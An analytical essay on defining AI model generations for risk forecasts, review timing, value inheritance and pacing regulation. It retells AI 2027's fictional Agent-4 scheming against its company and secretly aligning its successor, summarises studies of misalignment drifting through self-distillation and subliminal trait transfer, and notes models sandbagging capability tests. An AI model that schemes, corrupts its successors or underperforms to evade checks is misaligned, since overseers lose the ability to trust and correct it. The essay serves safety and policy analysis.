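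This is a good reply, but it requires counting the dangerous events themselves, which none of the four definitions does exactly. The pretraining rule comes closest for architectures, but it counts a new network with an old design and misses a risky change to an existing network, such as adding neuralese.

The formula also assumes that each replacement carries an independent risk of losing the values. If a flaw in the training method causes the loss, the outcomes of different replacements are linked. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the method fails from the start and a 99 percent chance that it always works. The values then have a 99 percent chance of surviving 365 updates, the same as for one update. The formula further assumes that lost values never return, although a company that notices the problem can restore an earlier checkpoint.

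### Review time

Another argument is that people must finish reviewing each model before the next one replaces it, but in a fast takeoff new models will arrive in less time than a proper review takes. At Greenblatt's pace, whether a six-week review finishes in time depends on how a generation is defined. Tenfold jumps are two months apart, but fourfold jumps are only five weeks apart.

It is more useful to ask how far the best model advances during a review. If effective compute grows by $g$ OOMs a year and a review takes $R$ years, it grows by a factor of

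$$10^{gR}$$

before the review ends. For a six-week review in Greenblatt's year, this factor is 4.9. At the recent growth rate of 15-fold a year, it is only 1.4. The reviewers can keep up if their findings still hold for a model with about five times the effective compute of the one they tested.

The definition of a generation matters if a regulator makes the company stop for a review after each one. With a six-week stop after every tenfold jump, the 6 OOMs would take about 20 months instead of 12. With a stop after every fourfold jump, they would take about 26 months. The size of a generation is then a policy choice, and a smaller size adds more delay.

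Examining one set of weights isn't enough for a result to carry over to the next checkpoint. Reviewers also need to know how the company will produce later checkpoints, including the data and rewards it will use, and how much more capable a model can become before the tests stop being informative. Finally, they need a fixed model to compare later ones against. Anthropic's old policy used the last fully assessed model, while *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for self-improving models, uses the initial model.

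Changing the training procedure can invalidate a review even if the weights are almost the same. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out that people must recheck earlier guarantees when an AI system revises the mechanism that selects its successors. How well such guarantees hold over long sequences of updates is an open question.

Some forecasters assume that a review no longer applies once a model learns something important. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario that sets out Plan A, recommends delaying superintelligence to 2040. In a passage quoted in the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning in 2031. At that point, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe, depend on studying the model before deployment. Letting models gain new capabilities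 afterwards "would invalidate the whole approach", so the US and China agree to ban the technique. By this standard, a review stops being valid when the model gains a new capability, which an update to the weights may or may not bring.

Reviewers can also fall behind without any new model. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day, so their backlog would grow even if Agent-3 had no successor. OpenBrain keeps the workload manageable by having Agent-2 help supervise, but Agent-2 is less capable than Agent-3.

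### Inheritance through weights, data and design

In the inheritance argument, a model with the wrong values helps make its successor and passes those values on. Each successor does the same, so one bad model corrupts every later one. A forecaster can work out from the number of generations how many times the values would be passed on, but not by what means.

A successor can start from its predecessor's weights, in which case it begins with all of the predecessor's dispositions, which further training preserves or changes. Or a company can train the successor from random weights, using data the predecessor wrote and a design it proposed. The new network has no dispositions at first, and it acquires the predecessor's values only if something in the data or the design carries them over.

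In *AI 2027*, alignment worsens across generations even when a model inherits its predecessor's weights. *AI 2027* describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned and Agent-3 as misaligned but not adversarial, meaning that Agent-3 is honest only about things its training can check but does not plot against the company. Agent-4 does plot against the company, although it began as a copy of Agent-3.

AI 2027 attributes this decline to how the models are trained. OpenBrain first successfully trains Agent-3 to be helpful, harmless and honest. It then trains the model to succeed at long, difficult tasks, which gradually changes what counts as honest and how much honesty matters compared with finishing the job. Useful habits such as gathering resources or flattering people start as means to an end and become goals. Agent-4's much heavier training continues the process. Agent-3's copies try to align Agent-4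 with the Spec, OpenBrain's written description of how its models should behave, but they can't reliably tell whether they have succeeded.

Agent-4 is not a new generation under the pretraining rule, so a forecaster who assigned a risk to each new pretraining run would assign none to the step where things go most badly wrong in the story.

The step from Agent-4 to Agent-5 is the reverse case. Agent-5 has a very different architecture, so Agent-4 can't rely on its own dispositions surviving in the weights. It plans to design Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4 while appearing to follow the Spec. AI 2027 treats this as a difficult technical problem that Agent-4 is able to solve. Agent-4 could therefore deliberately pass its values to a network with a new design, even though values can change by accident when a single network is trained further.

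All of this is fiction, and the writers describe their account of the models' psychology as speculative. But researchers have begun to test for the deliberate route. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the training data affects a model's alignment, includes a question based on *AI 2027* in which the model has to decide whether to secretly align its successor with its own values. The study also points to a less direct form of inheritance, in which a network trained from random weights can still learn from what people have written about earlier models.

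### Experiments on traits passing between models

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes the experiment closest to Agent-3's decline. The researchers repeatedly trained models to imitate themselves, with no new network and no badly behaved teacher. In each round, the current model served as the teacher and saw a short extra cue, such as the word "Excellent". They trained the same model to make the teacher's word-by-word predictions without the cue, and the updated model became the next teacher.

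The experiment trained models on only 20 harmful requests, all of which they had initially refused or answered safely, and then measured how often they complied with 440 others. With "Excellent" as the cue and the teacher writing the answers, compliance rose from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4 14B and from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen3 14B, both mid-sized open models. When the student wrote the answers instead, compliance with the same cue reached 47 to 57 percent. A control cue telling the model not to help left its behaviour about the same or made it safer.

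A more realistic version replaced the fixed cue with feedback from a simulated user who praised refusals. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31 percent to as much as 64 percent.

These figures come from the stage of training at which the models scored worst, so they show how far the drift can go rather than where it would typically end. Harmless training prompts didn't cause the problem when chosen at random, but they could when the researchers used a method designed to find the most damaging ones. With the teacher writing the answers to those prompts, compliance reached 70 to 83 percent.

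The models' performance on mathematics and on following instructions stayed intact as they went from refusing most harmful requests to accepting nearly all of them. They would therefore count as new generations only under the weight-update rule, not under the pretraining, effective-compute or capability-tier rules. The gradual rise in acceptance also fits poorly with the formula for accumulated risk, in which a model either keeps its values or loses them all at once.

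Other experiments test whether a trait can pass through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, trained a student on 10,000 of the results, and asked the student about its favourite animal.

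The effect could be strong. A Qwen model's rate of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. But this depended on the training method. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights $W_0$ fixed and adds a small trained correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $\alpha$ scales the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be. The trait transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when the researchers trained every weight. A company that updates all the weights, as Cursor does with Composer, may face less risk from this channel.

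The trait also depended on context. The student learned from examples that began with a standard introduction that identified it as Qwen. When the researchers removed this introduction before asking about animals, only 12.9 percent of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Reviewers who tested the student without the introduction would have missed most of the effect, so a review also has to cover the prompts the company will use.

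A teacher's preferences can pass to students through text as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained students on a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary text. The students' preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of that animal. This makes it hard to block inheritance by reading the training data and removing suspicious passages. However, a preference for an animal is very different from a plan to deceive a company, and neither experiment shows that such a plan would pass on in the same way.

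When a company trains each model only on its predecessor's output, the number of handovers can matter in its own right. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats a model's knowledge as a collection of items, some common and some rare, and each new model as a random sample of the last. The paper borrows this process from population genetics. If a rare item makes up a fraction $f$ of the output and the company draws $n$ samples, the next model misses it entirely with probability

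$$(1-f)^n$$

An item that appears once in 10,000 samples has a 37 percent chance of vanishing when the company draws 10,000 of them.

Suppose the company has a million samples to use over a year. If it spreads them over ten generations, random sampling removes about 0.01 percent of the variety, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen items differ. If it spreads them over a thousand generations, random sampling removes about 63 percent. The total amount of data is the same, but each of the thousand models sees only 1,000 samples.

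The number of generations does have this effect, but only when each new model has to relearn everything from a sample. A model that continues from old weights doesn't have to do this, and adding real data can restore what earlier models lost. A company can also merge the weights of two models, which gives the result two parents, so the models no longer form a single line of descent.

Selection can add to these random losses. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), even small random changes between generations helped deceptive beliefs spread through a simulated population of models. Review by people with no stake in a model's survival reduced the problem.

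### What the pacing proposals limit

Governments would have to choose a unit for measuring the pace of AI development before they could limit it. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several options for domestic rules. None of the main proposals directly limits the number of generations, but some depend on when a model counts as new.

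| Proposal | What it limits | How a developer could comply in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on new training runs | Number of runs | Keep training an existing model |
| Cap on training compute | Operations per run | Split one run into several stages |
| Minimum share of compute for outside customers | Compute left for research | Have a customer generate training data |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Time since training | Treat later updates as maintenance |
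| Capability ceiling | Test performance | Make the model underperform on tests |
| Cap on monthly risk | Assessors' estimates | Persuade assessors that the model is safe |

A reader's *Executive summary* says Plan A begins with a worldwide pause on "all new model training runs". Read literally, that wording would let a company continue reinforcement learning on a model it already has. The summary suggests enforcing the pause by checking that chips are only running models, not training them. This would close the loophole because the check would cover all training, whether new or continued.

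AI Futures Project's simplest domestic option works similarly. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for any kind of training. They could still prepare by generating large amounts of training data before the pause, and human researchers could make existing models cheaper to run.

A less drastic version reserves 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would then be tempted to label capabilities research as safety research. To discourage this, AI Futures Project would require them to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so a company that cheated would reveal its discoveries to its competitors. But researchers might then avoid testing the company's newest methods for fear of revealing them.

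*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes setting thresholds in FLOP and verifying compliance by tracking chips. Companies could avoid a threshold for each run by dividing their training into several runs, unless the rule counts all the compute used to train a model. Better software would also keep raising the effective compute of the largest permitted run, but the agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence.

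The option that depends most on how a generation is defined would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. AI Futures Project argues that this would delay when a model could sabotage research or align its successor with itself. The rule would also restrict companies most in a fast takeoff, because effective compute grows about 8-fold in nine months at the recent rate but would grow about 30,000-fold at Greenblatt's pace.

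But a model like Agent-2 never finishes training. If its developer counts its age from the start of the original training run, the rule permits a version whose weights were updated yesterday. If its age is counted from the latest update, the developer must keep a frozen copy and use only that. A regulator could enforce this stricter reading by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights and checking that the file hasn't changed. Even then, the developer could improve the old model's scaffold or let it think for longer.

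Capability ceilings avoid the problem of dating a model. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the US and China raise a shared ceiling together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human geniuses. To evade the ceiling, a company could train a model to do badly on the official tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model on research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, and by having AI systems review the company's work. The tests would also have to cover the best available scaffold, or a company could keep the model below the ceiling while the model and scaffold together exceeded it.

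Someone also has to decide disputed cases. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for this, and that the fight over continual learning ends with the two presidents bargaining and threatening each other. One of the scenario's creators replied that deciding cases one by one would still be much better than the present situation. That may be true, but a company with a new training method would have a strong incentive to describe it as a minor update to an approved one.

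AI Futures Project's preferred long-term option is to limit the risk itself, for example to 1 percent per company per month. Its illustration starts from a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, which regulation reduces to about 40 percent. With three companies at the monthly limit, the formula for accumulated risk reaches that total in about 17 months:

$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 17} \approx 0.40$$

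Renaming a model doesn't change the number of months, so a company can't get a larger allowance by counting its generations differently. The total risk allowed does depend on how long the rule lasts. If the three companies stayed at the limit for five years, the chance of a takeover would reach 84 percent. A government that slows AI development this way also has to lower the monthly limit, or the extra time will allow more risk than the fast takeoff it was meant to prevent.
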